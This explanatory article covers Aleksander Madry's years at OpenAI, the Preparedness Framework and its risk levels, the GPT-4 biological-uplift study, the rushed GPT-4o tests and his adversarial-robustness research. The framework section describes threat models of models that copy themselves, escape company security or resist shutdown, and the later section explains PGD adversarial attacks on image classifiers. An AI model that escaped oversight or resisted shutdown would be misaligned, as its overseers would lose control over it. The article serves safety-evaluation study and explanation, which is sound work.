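# Aleksander Madry's departure from OpenAI

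## What did Aleksander Madry announce in May 2026?

On 21 May 2026, Aleksander Madry (Mądry in Polish) wrote on X that he was leaving OpenAI after almost three years and would turn to AI and the economy. Madry is a computer scientist and a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He was the first person to run OpenAI's work on catastrophic risks from AI, but the company moved him to research on reasoning in July 2024.

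He left without a public dispute. According to AIChief's *Aleksander Madry Exits OpenAI*, a short summary of an item in The Verge, he intends to start a new venture on the economic implications of AI. "Venture" could mean a company or a research project, and the summary gives no name or start date. The summary opens with a safety job he no longer held, which is the main reason his departure made news.

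### Madry before OpenAI

Madry earned his doctorate at MIT in 2011 with a thesis on algorithms for graphs, the networks of points and links used to model things like roads and data traffic. The thesis won an MIT prize for the best doctoral theses in computer science. He spent a year as a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft Research New England, then joined the faculty of EPFL, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, where he stayed until early 2015. His homepage lists MIT teaching starting that autumn. He holds MIT's Cadence Design Systems chair of computing.

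At MIT his work shifted from the theory of algorithms to machine learning, particularly robustness, meaning whether a system keeps working when its inputs change, by accident or because someone is attacking it. He also took an interest in policy, teaching a course called "AI, Decision Making, and Society" in autumn 2022 and testifying before the US Congress in March 2023. His official biography for that testimony, *Dr. Aleksander Mądry, MIT*, lists him as director of the MIT Center for Deployable Machine Learning and co-lead of the MIT AI Policy Forum. The last course on his homepage dates from spring 2023, which fits a move to OpenAI in mid-2023, on leave from MIT.

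There is no sign yet that he has returned to MIT. In August 2026, eleven weeks after the announcement, his homepage still listed him as "on leave from MIT" and at OpenAI. This is weak evidence either way because he seems to update the site rarely; its list of selected papers stops at 2021. A professor on leave normally keeps their position, so he could return without a new appointment.

### What OpenAI means by preparedness

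OpenAI develops large AI models and sells access to them. Its 2020 *Organizational update* described the company's mission as general-purpose AI that is "safe and reliable" and benefits all humanity. The update also noted the launch of GPT-3, a language model, and of the company's first commercial product, an interface that let other people's software send prompts to its models. So OpenAI was both committed to safety and selling ever stronger models well before Madry arrived. Forlini (2026) reported in *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker* that by August 2026 OpenAI was planning to sell shares to the public.

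Madry's job concerned frontier models, the industry's term for AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time. GPT-3 was one in 2020 and GPT-4 was one in early 2023, but neither would count today. Frontier models need separate attention because their developers cannot tell from the design alone what a new one will be able to do, so they have to train it and then test it. For example, a model that learns to write good software may also become good at finding security flaws in other people's software, whether or not anyone intended it.

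OpenAI defines catastrophic risk as a risk of very large economic damage, or of severe harm or death to many people. When the company announced the Preparedness team in 2023, the dangers it named ranged from phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) to nuclear threats, according to Anthony Ha's TechCrunch article *OpenAI is looking for a new Head of Preparedness*. One fraudulent email is not a catastrophe, but phishing makes more sense on this list if a model can write a convincing personal message to each of several million people. The definition excludes much of what people ordinarily call AI safety, such as preventing a chatbot from insulting customers or giving bad tax advice.

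Madry set up OpenAI's Preparedness team to evaluate models for catastrophic risks before their public release, according to The Information's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. At OpenAI, "preparedness" means finding out what harm a model could do and having protections ready before it can cause that harm. The company set out its rules for this work in its Preparedness Framework.

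Some of these dangers became much less hypothetical after Madry left the post. In December 2025, when OpenAI was looking for a new head of preparedness, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that models had become so good at computer security that they were "beginning to find critical vulnerabilities". Ha described the job as covering issues from computer security to mental health, a wider range than catastrophic risk strictly defined.

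The Preparedness team did only part of OpenAI's safety work, although descriptions of Madry sometimes suggest otherwise. In 2024, for example, Science in Poland, a news portal of the Polish Press Agency's foundation, described his team as the one responsible for AI safety. OpenAI had other safety groups, including an "AGI readiness" team, which dealt with how ready the company and the world were for AI that matches people at most kinds of work. The company disbanded that team in October 2024, according to *End of an Era* in the newsletter Obsolete. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had broken up the Preparedness team in July 2026, two months after Madry's announcement, but OpenAI rejects that account, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

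### When he held the safety post

Some reports of the departure misdate Madry's move out of the safety post. AIChief put it "last summer", which in May 2026 would mean the summer of 2025. The blog post *Aleksander Madry Leaves OpenAI to Focus on AI's Economic Impact* gives the same date. AIChief credits The Verge with the original report, so the error may have started there.

The move happened a year earlier, in July 2024. The Information broke the story the week after OpenAI's leaders told staff about it. Obsolete's October 2024 article on the AGI readiness team also dates his removal from a senior safety role to July. In April 2025, before the summer when the move supposedly happened, Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* went through the original members of the Safety and Security Committee, a board-level body that OpenAI formed in May 2024 to oversee its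 safety decisions. Madry was one of them. By then, only two, head of security Matt Knight and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, were still in the same or similar roles.

Madry led preparedness at OpenAI for about nine months, from October 2023 to July 2024. He then spent more than twice as long on reasoning research, which concerns models that work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. By the time he resigned, OpenAI had a different head of preparedness, hired earlier in 2026, as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. Madry was therefore not OpenAI's safety chief when he left, although the blog post is headed "A Key OpenAI Safety Leader Just Left" and interprets his exit as a "move from safety research to economic impact".

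OpenAI took Madry off the team studying catastrophic scenarios almost two years before he resigned. Had it done so in the summer of 2025, the gap would have been less than a year, and the resignation could pass for a delayed protest. A connection is still possible, but the timing does little to support one. Because of the gap, he also did not go straight from studying catastrophic scenarios to studying economic disruption. There is even less support, then, for the blog post's theory that his change of subject hints that economic disruption may be the more pressing problem.

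His career at the company, in order:

- Mid-2023: Madry joins OpenAI on leave from MIT.
- October 2023: OpenAI announces the Preparedness team, with Madry as its head.
- May 2024: He becomes one of the original members of the Safety and Security Committee.
- July 2024: OpenAI takes him off preparedness and gives him a research role on reasoning.
- 21 May 2026: He announces on X that he is leaving to work on AI and the economy.

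## What was the head of preparedness supposed to do?

The head of preparedness ran the team that measured how dangerous OpenAI's models were becoming, and recommended what to do about it. Under the rules OpenAI adopted while Madry held the post, the chief executive, not the head of preparedness, decided whether to release a model, and only the board could overturn that decision.

### When OpenAI set up the team and published its rules

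OpenAI announced the team in October 2023 and published the Preparedness Framework in December, though some later accounts give December for both. The October date comes from an update that OpenAI (2023) issued on the 26th, ahead of a summit on AI safety in the UK. In its announcement of the team, *Frontier risk and preparedness*, OpenAI promised a "Risk-Informed Development Policy" that would cover how it tested its models, what protections it used and who was accountable.

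By 6 December, OpenAI was calling this document the Preparedness Framework. That day, Madry told a US Senate forum that the team was already at work but the company was still developing the framework, according to the *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023). In a talk dated three days later, *Preparedness @ OpenAI* (2023), he said the framework was nearly finished.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* came out on 18 December 2023. Madry ran the team for almost eight weeks before it had published rules and for about seven months afterwards.

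### What the team was for

In his December talk, Madry placed Preparedness between two other teams at OpenAI. Safety Systems worked to stop people from misusing the company's products. Superalignment worried about "bad AIs doing bad things to people". Preparedness was to study what people with bad intentions could do with AI, how that would change as models improved, and how to contain it.

The division was less clear in practice. The framework also covered models that copy themselves or resist being shut down, which sounds more like Superalignment's subject. Madry's team measured those abilities, though other teams did much of the research on controlling them.

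Madry described the job as measuring the current level of risk, forecasting how it would change, and working out procedures for protecting people against it. He wanted evidence for reassuring conclusions as well as alarming ones, and argued that the team needed a very good basis for saying that a risk was not real yet.

Forecasting mattered because some protections take a long time to build. If OpenAI discovered a dangerous ability only after training a model, it might not have time to improve its security before someone tried to steal the model. Madry also wanted the team to weigh the benefits of AI against the risks, and he told the Senate forum much the same.

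The team also had to look for dangers not yet on its list. It collected ideas through a public competition that offered each of the ten best entries $25,000 in credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI received hundreds of submissions, and roughly 70% of entrants stressed the risk of models making malicious people more persuasive. The winning ideas included setting off a financial crisis and interfering with patients' medicine doses. OpenAI also used the competition to recruit.

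### Four kinds of danger, four levels

The framework defined catastrophic economic damage as hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI then chose four categories to track: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, meaning how much a model can do without human direction.

Each category had four levels. In simplified form, a model reached a level if it could do the following:

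| Category | Low | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Help attackers with side tasks such as translation | Make attackers much more productive, for example twice as fast at key tasks | Break into well-defended targets without human help, or carry out a whole attack from a detailed plan | Find and exploit unknown flaws in any software, or devise and run a new kind of attack from a goal alone |
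| CBRN | Give no more help than textbooks and search engines | Help experts create a known threat | Let an expert develop a new threat, or help someone with basic training create one | Let an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, help anyone create a known one, or complete the process itself with the right equipment |
| Persuasion | Match a low-quality article | Match a typical opinion piece or conversation | Match a person able to change opinion across a country | Convince almost anyone to act against their own interest |
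| Model autonomy | Take single steps on instruction | Chain steps together and acquire resources, or complete well-defined coding tasks | Do open-ended AI research tasks that are a significant step towards self-improvement | Survive and copy itself outside OpenAI, escape the company's security, or do AI research entirely alone |

In the CBRN category, the levels depend largely on who could do harm with the model's help. At medium, the model helps people who are already experts; at high, someone who has taken an introductory university course in a relevant subject; and at critical, anyone.

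Autonomy is on the list for a different reason. A model that can copy itself to other computers may be very hard to switch off. A model that can do AI research alone could improve itself, then use its new abilities to improve itself again. OpenAI feared such a cycle could move faster than people could follow.

OpenAI kept the categories separate because abilities do not all improve at the same rate, and one dangerous ability is enough to cause a catastrophe. It described the categories as a minimal set of "tripwires" and accepted that the list was almost certainly incomplete. It also called its estimates of the medium and higher levels speculative because it had little research to base them on.

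### How a model got its scores

The Preparedness team was to score every category twice, before and after safeguards. The framework's own terms for this were "pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation".

For the score before safeguards, the team had to look for the worst the model could do. It would write prompts designed to bring out the dangerous ability and test versions of the model with extra training for a particular kind of misuse. An ordinary chatbot might refuse to help with a cyberattack, for example, but may still have the skill. The team would then run the same tests on a version with safeguards, again looking for the worst case.

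OpenAI needed the score after safeguards to estimate the danger from the product customers would use, and the score before safeguards to estimate the danger if the model were stolen. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can try to remove its refusals and will not be subject to OpenAI's monitoring. The framework therefore tied security to the score before safeguards.

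A model's overall score was its highest score in any category. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, published shortly after Madry lost the post, rated GPT-4o low in three categories and borderline medium in persuasion, which made it medium risk overall. Averaging the scores would have been a serious mistake, because a low risk in persuasion doesn't reduce the risk that a model could help design weapons.

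The team had to repeat its tests often enough to catch any significant change in ability, including before, during and after training. The framework required new tests whenever "effective compute" more than doubled, or after a major advance in algorithms. Effective compute usually means the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in how efficiently developers use it. If a new model took ten times the effective compute of the last one, it would pass three doublings, so the team would have to test it at least three times during training.

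### What the scores allowed

The scores had four main consequences:

- **Release:** OpenAI could release a model only if its overall score after safeguards was medium or low.
- **Further development:** OpenAI could continue developing a model only if its overall score after safeguards was high or lower. Work to make the model safer could go on regardless.
- **Security:** If any score before safeguards reached high, OpenAI had to strengthen its protection against theft.
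- **Evidence about the model's behaviour:** If any score before safeguards reached critical, OpenAI needed dependable evidence that the model would not start critical-level tasks unless someone explicitly told it to.

If the team expected a model to reach the high or critical level, OpenAI was also supposed to have the protections ready by the time it did. The limits on release and development were still in force in February 2025, when OpenAI (2025) restated them for a summit in Paris.

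To see how this works, take an invented model with the following scores:

| Category | Before safeguards | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | High | Medium |
| CBRN | Critical | High |
| Persuasion | Medium | Low |
| Model autonomy | Medium | Medium |
| **Overall (highest score)** | **Critical** | **High** |

OpenAI is not allowed to release this model because its overall score after safeguards is high, and the limit for release is medium. Three of the four categories are within the limit, but the CBRN score alone sets the overall score.

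OpenAI may continue to develop a model that scores critical before safeguards and high after them, since high is within the limit for development. Because of the critical score, the company must also tighten its security and have good evidence that the model will not begin critical-level tasks by itself.

Suppose OpenAI then plans to offer the model only to a small group of vetted laboratories. The framework counted restricted access as a possible safeguard, so the team could test whether it brought the CBRN score down to medium. If it did, OpenAI could release the model to those laboratories. If instead the safeguards proved useless and the CBRN score after safeguards rose to critical, OpenAI would have to stop making the model more capable until it had better safeguards.

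Changing the cybersecurity score after safeguards from medium to low would make no difference to either decision. Neither level restricts anything.

### Who advised, who decided and who could overrule

A finding by Madry's team was supposed to go through these steps:

1. The Preparedness team tests the model, updates its scores and sends a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's leadership and the board.
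2. The Safety Advisory Group assesses the evidence. Its chair sends leadership a recommendation, with copies to the board and the Preparedness team.
3. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive has chosen, makes the decision.
4. The board can review the decision, reverse it or order a different course.

OpenAI's leadership appointed the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group after consulting the board, and the membership was to rotate every year. Madry said in his talk that it would include people from product and research as well as the safety teams. Leadership did not have to wait for the group's recommendation before making a decision, and OpenAI wrote that the group could not "filibuster".

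The team could ask for a faster review if a severe risk appeared suddenly. In OpenAI's example, researchers find a much better way to prompt a model, then forecast that its successor will reach the critical risk level in cybersecurity within six months. The advisory group and the chief executive agree to halt the successor's training until they have strong enough safeguards. The advisory group was also supposed to call for safety drills at least once a year, partly to test how the company's response would withstand pressures from its own business and culture.

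Madry therefore had no veto under these rules. His influence came mostly from the information in his team's reports. These went to the board automatically, so the chief executive was not supposed to be the directors' only source on how dangerous a model was. The reports' value depended on what the team put in them and whether the directors were willing to act on them.

### The study of GPT-4 and biological threats

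The main experiment of Madry's tenure tested whether GPT-4 could help people plan a biological attack. OpenAI published the results on 31 January 2024 as *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (LLM stands for "large language model"). Madry was the last of the paper's 13 listed authors.

The researchers recruited 50 biology experts with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. They randomly divided the experts into two groups, one that could use only the internet and one that could also use GPT-4, and did the same with the students.

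This comparison made the test more useful than asking GPT-4 dangerous questions, because an alarming answer adds little to the danger if anyone could find it with a search engine. The researchers wanted to measure "uplift", the extra help people get from the model beyond what they already have.

Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote five tasks covering the stages of creating a biological threat, from the initial idea to release. Each task involved a different process and biological agent, so participants could not combine their answers into a plan for one weapon. Participants had up to five hours. Experts graded the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used GPT-4.

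People with GPT-4 did slightly better on average:

| Measure (out of 10) | Gain for experts | Gain for students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

Access to GPT-4 did not make people faster or lead them to rate the tasks as easier. None of the gains was statistically significant, so the researchers could not rule out chance.

GPT-4 may still have helped. Each group had only about 25 people, too few to detect any but very large effects. The result also depended on the statistical method. The researchers compared the groups on several measures, for each task and for both experts and students. Making more comparisons raises the chance that one will look significant by luck, so they used a standard correction that requires stronger evidence for each. With 50 comparisons, for example, the correction would lower the usual 5% threshold to 0.1%. In a footnote,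 OpenAI acknowledged that the gain in accuracy would have been significant if the researchers had looked only at total accuracy and skipped the correction.

Researchers normally use such corrections to avoid reporting effects that do not exist. That priority makes sense in most of science, but less so for an early warning system, because a missed danger could lead to deaths, while a false alarm takes time and money. The study raises this problem.

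It is also unclear why the experts gained more than the students. The experts used a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the standard version. By one count, about 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts'. Some of the difference may therefore come from the safeguards rather than the experts' knowledge. For the same reason, the experts' gain may overstate how much GPT-4 could have helped the public at the time.

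Other features of the study could have made GPT-4 look less useful than it was. Participants worked alone, and the model could not browse the web or use other tools. On the other hand, the tasks tested only whether people could find and write down information. Making a biological weapon also takes laboratory skills and equipment, and the researchers thought a lack of these was more likely to hold attackers back than a lack of information. They were surprised by how much dangerous information was already online.

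The study is now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI rates the GPT-6.2 models it launched in November 2026 as High for biological and chemical capability, according to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). That rating does not by itself bar release, because OpenAI changed the framework in April 2025 to assess abilities and safeguards separately.

### Early objections and OpenAI's answers

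The GPT-4 study exposed a weakness in the framework's thresholds, which are of limited use if the people applying them cannot tell from a completed experiment whether a model has crossed them. To reach medium in the CBRN category, a model had to give experts "meaningfully improved assistance". OpenAI wrote that it did not know whether a gain of 0.88 points out of 10 was meaningful, and called for more research on where to draw the line.

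Critics complained that the framework was vague as soon as it came out. Zach Stein-Perlman, in a forum post titled *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, called it "clearly underspecified". He noted that the tests in the document were only illustrations and that OpenAI had not yet published any real scores, and he wanted more detail on what would count as dependable evidence that a critical-level model would behave. OpenAI had labelled the document a beta version and promised to update it as the science improved. That fairly reflected the state of the field, but it meant OpenAI had adopted rules before working out how to apply them.

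Mowshowitz thought some of the thresholds were too high as well as too vague. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, he welcomed the document and said it had exceeded his expectations, but he objected to where OpenAI had set the critical levels and the high level for autonomy. The critical level matters most here because development had to stop once a model reached it. If OpenAI set it too high, the company could keep improving a model that was already too dangerous to have. A later forum post about GPT-4o, also titled *GPT-4o System Card*, added that the medium thresholds "don't matter at all". This is correct for the limits on release and development, although a move from low to medium could still serve as an early warning.

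Another problem was that OpenAI was evaluating itself. After Madry's talk in December 2023, an audience member objected that an advisory group made up only of OpenAI staff would have a selection bias, since people who choose to work at the company may think alike. Madry agreed that this could lead to groupthink. He replied that the group existed to guide the company's internal decisions and would also consider outside views. He added that OpenAI was helping to build a community of independent testers and auditors.

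The framework provided for independent audits of the scores, but it set no date for the first one and left the timing to the advisory group, leadership and the board. In its examples, OpenAI assumed an audit only if "qualified and effective auditors can be found". So Madry's answer was reasonable as a plan, but it gave outsiders no power to check the company's work. Mowshowitz similarly wrote that the framework relied on OpenAI honouring its spirit and not gaming the measurements.

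The last objection concerned the chief executive's power. Leadership chose the advisory group, could act without it and made the final decision on its recommendations. Those recommendations could include changes to the framework, so leadership could approve new limits on itself. OpenAI's answer was that the board could hold back a model even if leadership considered it safe, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023).

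Formally, this was a real check, but directors might not have found it easy to use. Only weeks before the framework appeared, the board had removed Altman as chief executive, and he had quickly returned. In the framework's two example scenarios, one about persuasion and one about cybersecurity, the advisory group accepts the Preparedness team's evidence, leadership agrees with the group and the board has no need to intervene. OpenAI gave no example in which the team thought a model was too dangerous and the chief executive disagreed.

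## Why was he moved out of the post in July 2024?

There is no public evidence that Madry and Altman had such a disagreement. OpenAI said it moved Madry because it wanted him for an important research project and was bringing its safety teams together. Both reasons are plausible, but neither explains why he could not have led the combined teams. He lost his authority over safety when he was moved.

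### How the news came out

OpenAI's leaders told staff about the move in the week of 15 July 2024. The Information reported on 23 July that they said Madry would take on a "bigger role within the research organization" and do fundamental work on reasoning. A person who had seen the announcement thought the new job looked much less prominent than his old one.

OpenAI made no public announcement. Neither the company nor Madry had responded to Reuters's questions when it ran its first story, Kaur's *OpenAI reassigns AI safety leader Madry, The Information reports*. Altman replied on X later that day. He wrote that Madry was working on a new and very important research project, and that two executives, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng, were taking over the Preparedness team "as part of unifying our safety work", according to Kaur and Biswas's *OpenAI assigns new project to AI safety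 leader Madry in revamp*. The Information had reported that Tejal Patwardhan, a researcher at OpenAI, would manage much of the team's work.

Madry never returned to the post, although Reuters made the arrangement sound temporary by reporting that Candela and Weng were taking over "in the meanwhile". Those words are the reporters' paraphrase.

CNBC confirmed the move with its own sources and wrote that OpenAI had "removed" Madry. OpenAI told CNBC that he would still do core safety work in his new role, according to NBC Connecticut's reprint of the story, *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. In all these accounts, he stopped running Preparedness and started working on reasoning, but they differ on whether this was a promotion or a demotion.

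### An ally of Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been fully candid with it. Madry resigned that night, along with research director Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, a researcher who had spent seven years at the company, several people told The Information. OpenAI had announced Madry's team three weeks earlier. His resignation is probably why The Information's headline called him a "onetime ally" of Altman.

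Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then offered to set up a research unit under Altman and Greg Brockman, who had resigned as OpenAI's president. Axios' *Microsoft hires Sam Altman and Greg Brockman* (2023) reports that Brockman named Madry, Pachocki and Sidor as part of the initial team. The plan lapsed when Altman got his job back five days after losing it. In his message to staff, recorded in Altman and Taylor's *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, Altman called the three "exceptional talents" and said he was happy that they had "rejoined to move us and our research forward".

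Nothing public shows that Madry and Altman fell out, although the word "onetime" suggests they did. Madry had been willing to give up his job when the board removed Altman. He is therefore unlikely to have been a safety rebel whom Altman wanted out of the way, though he might still have opposed Altman over a dangerous model.

OpenAI still trusted him with safety in late May 2024. On 28 May, the board formed a Safety and Security Committee of four directors, including Altman, and five staff: Madry, Weng, Pachocki, head of alignment science John Schulman and head of security Matt Knight (OpenAI, 2024). The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safety processes and recommend improvements.

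Madry lost his post about seven weeks into that review. OpenAI had listed him on the committee as head of preparedness, so his seat may have depended on the job. Neither Reuters nor CNBC reported whether he kept the seat. In September, OpenAI reorganised the committee as an independent body, and Altman left it, as Morris reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board* (2024).

If OpenAI's leaders lost confidence in Madry, they probably did so between late May and mid-July. They may instead have kept their confidence in him but wanted him elsewhere.

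### The rushed tests of GPT-4o

The most serious dispute about the Preparedness team's work concerned GPT-4o, a model that handles speech and images as well as text. Its launch on 13 May 2024 was OpenAI's first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework, according to a Washington Post story of 12 July, reprinted in the Sun Journal. The story came out days before OpenAI told staff that Madry was moving.

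Three people told the Post that some safety staff had felt pressure to hurry the tests to meet a launch date OpenAI's leaders had set. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." The company had invited employees to a launch party before testing began.

A representative of the Preparedness team, whom the Post did not name, gave a milder account. He said one week had been enough to complete the tests but acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed". He had foreseen the problem in April and agreed on a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

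The team also held practice runs and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be ready as soon as the model was, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to study the results.

The fallback was sensible because it let OpenAI keep its launch date without releasing a model that had failed its tests. But it could only work if the team finished the tests in time and could trust the results. Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) reported in *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI* that OpenAI had not entirely finished or verified its safety testing by the launch. The preliminary assessment was that the model was safe.

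One of their sources said that the safety teams had nine days and worked more than 20 hours a day. The Post's figure of one week may cover only the Preparedness team's tests. The teams begged Murati for more time, the source said, and she told them the date could not change. Google was due to present new AI features on 14 May, and OpenAI wanted to go first.

The same source described a more worrying problem. After the launch, a safety researcher found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion and told colleagues that the risk might be high rather than medium, which would have barred release. If the researcher was right, OpenAI had broken its central rule the first time it mattered, apparently without knowing it. OpenAI replied that the higher ratings came from a flaw in the later tests, that medium was correct, and that hundreds of millions of people had used the model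 safely. Their safe use is weak evidence about persuasion, because people persuaded of something false don't usually report it as a safety incident.

No source supports the idea that this dispute led to Madry's removal, whether because OpenAI's leaders blamed him for a chaotic process or because he had complained too much about the lack of time. The team's representative told the Post that Preparedness had the full support of top executives, and that "we are rethinking our whole way of doing it". OpenAI also promised to allow more time in future. So the company was already likely to change how it organised its testing, whoever was in charge.

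### Superalignment and the senators' letter

OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after launching it. Both of the team's leaders had resigned, and the company moved some of the members to other teams. Days later, Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) reported that the company had never delivered the computing power it had promised for the team's research. OpenAI moved Madry out of his post as head of Preparedness about two months after breaking up Superalignment.

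That seems to cast doubt on OpenAI's commitment to safety, but Madry stayed and didn't accuse the company of neglecting it. Jan Leike, one of Superalignment's leaders, publicly made that accusation as he left.

Members of Congress were also starting to ask questions. On 22 July, five senators wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety and employment practices. News reports called them Democrats, although one of the five, Angus King of Maine, is an independent. Their letter, published by the U.S. Senate (2024), contained twelve numbered questions and asked for answers by 13 August. Among other things, the senators wanted to know:

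- whether OpenAI would keep its promise to spend 20% of its computing power on safety research;
- whether it would stop enforcing permanent non-disparagement agreements, contracts that bar former employees from criticising the company;
- how employees could raise concerns about safety, and what happened when they did;
- how it planned to stop people from stealing its models;
- whether it let independent experts test its systems before release, and whether it would let US government agencies test its next major model.

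The letter cited the Post's story about GPT-4o but did not mention Madry and contained no question about who ran the Preparedness team. On 1 August, Senator Chuck Grassley (2024), a Republican, also wrote to Altman and cited the story, so the concern was not limited to one party.

CNBC and Obsolete both pointed out that OpenAI moved Madry just days before the senators wrote. The order of events was:

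- **12 July:** The Washington Post publishes its story about the GPT-4o tests.
- **15–19 July:** OpenAI's leaders tell staff that Madry is changing jobs.
- **22 July:** The senators send their letter.
- **23 July:** The Information reports the move, and Altman replies on X.

The closeness of the move and the senators' letter does not show that one caused the other. OpenAI told staff about the move before the senators sent the letter, so the letter can't have prompted it unless the company knew the letter was coming, and there is no evidence that it did. The senators probably weren't reacting to the move either, since the news broke a day after they wrote. OpenAI also had so much bad publicity about safety that summer that almost any date for the move would have been close to some of it. In June, for example, current and former employees published an open letter calling for better protection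 for whistleblowers.

### Promotion, demotion or merger?

OpenAI's claim that Madry was getting a bigger role became easier to believe within two months. On 12 September, the company released o1, a model designed to be better at reasoning, and Kahn and colleagues reported that Altman had pushed for a fast launch to show investors that OpenAI was still ahead. Wojciech Zaremba, one of the company's founders, wrote that he and a senior colleague had had "a fierce conflict about compute" for the work that became o1, which suggests it was a major project. So Madry was joining a field that OpenAI cared about a great deal, and his ally Pachocki, who had resigned alongside him in 2023, was by then the company's chief scientist.

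However, a bigger role "within the research organization" is not necessarily a bigger role in the company. When Madry left the preparedness post, he gave up a team whose monthly reports were supposed to go to the board, and he gave up representing OpenAI's work on catastrophic risk in public, as he had at the Senate forum. Companies also tend to describe reassignments kindly, so the phrase "bigger role" is weak evidence by itself.

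The main evidence for a demotion comes from the person who told The Information that the new job looked less prominent. This person had seen the announcement and was well placed to compare the two roles as OpenAI described them. But a less prominent job can still be more important to the company, and the person did not say why OpenAI made the change.

A former senior employee made a stronger claim to Obsolete in April 2025, calling the reassignment particularly alarming and saying that Madry was at one point the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". The source is anonymous, was speaking nine months after the move and gave no example of Madry using this power, but the claim is still plausible. The framework gave Madry no veto, so any such power must have been largely informal, and his good relations with Altman may have been part of it. If so, his successors would not have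 inherited it with the job, and the change would have weakened the safety side of the company even if nobody intended that. The remark is therefore better evidence of the move's effect than of its motive.

Altman's point about unifying safety work has more support. Weng already ran the Safety Systems team, so giving her a share of Preparedness brought the two closer together. In September, OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* described a wider reorganisation of its research, safety and policy teams. By April 2025, the company had spread preparedness work across several teams.

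There was a practical reason to merge the teams, because the people testing a model needed to work closely with the people building its protections. But a manager in charge of both groups has a reason to want the protections to pass. A merger explains why OpenAI might not have wanted a separate head of preparedness, but it doesn't explain why the company chose Candela and Weng over Madry to run the combined work.

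Madry may have asked to move. He had spent his career in research, and neither Altman's post nor the announcement to staff, as reported, made clear whose idea the change was. He then stayed at OpenAI for another 22 months, which would be a long time if he saw the new job as a punishment. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI wanted him to work on reasoning, its most important new line of research, and used the move to put Preparedness under people who were already managing other work. If so, the move was a promotion in research but took away his authority over safety.

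## What research did he do before and after the safety post?

Madry became known at MIT for research on training neural networks to withstand deliberate attacks. After OpenAI moved him to a reasoning project in July 2024, he was credited on a test of how well AI systems do machine learning engineering and on research into using a model's written reasoning as a safety check. OpenAI has said very little publicly about the reasoning project.

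### Images that fool a classifier

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In the standard case, an attacker changes the pixels of a photo too slightly for a person to notice, and a network that had correctly labelled the photo as a dog now labels it as a plane. This is a security problem for systems like malware filters and face recognition, where someone may gain from a mistake.

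By 2017, researchers had proposed many defences against adversarial attacks, but they could rarely say which attacks a defence would stop. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) first specified what changes an attacker could make, then trained a network to withstand the worst of them. Madry is listed first only because the five authors are in alphabetical order.

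Madry worked on the theory of algorithms before he studied attacks on neural networks. His homepage lists four best-paper awards between 2010 and 2013, two of them for work on maximum flow, the problem of finding how much traffic a network can carry from one point to another. Maximum flow is an optimisation problem, and the 2017 paper treated attacks on neural networks as one too.

### Training against the worst case

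Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to make its average loss small. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network is on one example. Madry and colleagues added an attacker to the calculation:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, θ represents the network's weights and L is the loss. The attacker's change to the image is δ, and S is the set of allowed changes. The attacker chooses the change that makes the loss as large as possible, and training adjusts the weights to make this worst loss as small as possible.

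For colour images, the researchers let the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. This limit is easy to calculate with, but it is only a rough measure of whether two images look the same to a person. For example, it doesn't allow the attacker to rotate the photo.

The difficulty is finding the worst change, because nobody can check every possible one. The researchers used a method called projected gradient descent (PGD):

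1. Start from a random point within the allowed range around the image.
2. Calculate the gradient, which shows for each pixel whether a higher value would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every pixel by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel is now further from its original value than the rules allow, bring it back to the limit. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

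During training, they attacked each batch of images this way and then updated the weights using the attacked images and the correct labels, a method called adversarial training. Other researchers had already tried it with a simpler attack that takes one large step, but Madry and colleagues found that networks trained on that simpler attack had no resistance to PGD when the allowed changes were large.

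### A worked example

Suppose an image of a cat has only three pixels, with values of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. A linear classifier multiplies them by weights of 1, −2 and 3 and adds the results to get a score. If the score is above zero, it labels the image a cat. The score here is 0.6 − 1.0 + 0.6 = 0.2, so the classifier labels the image correctly.

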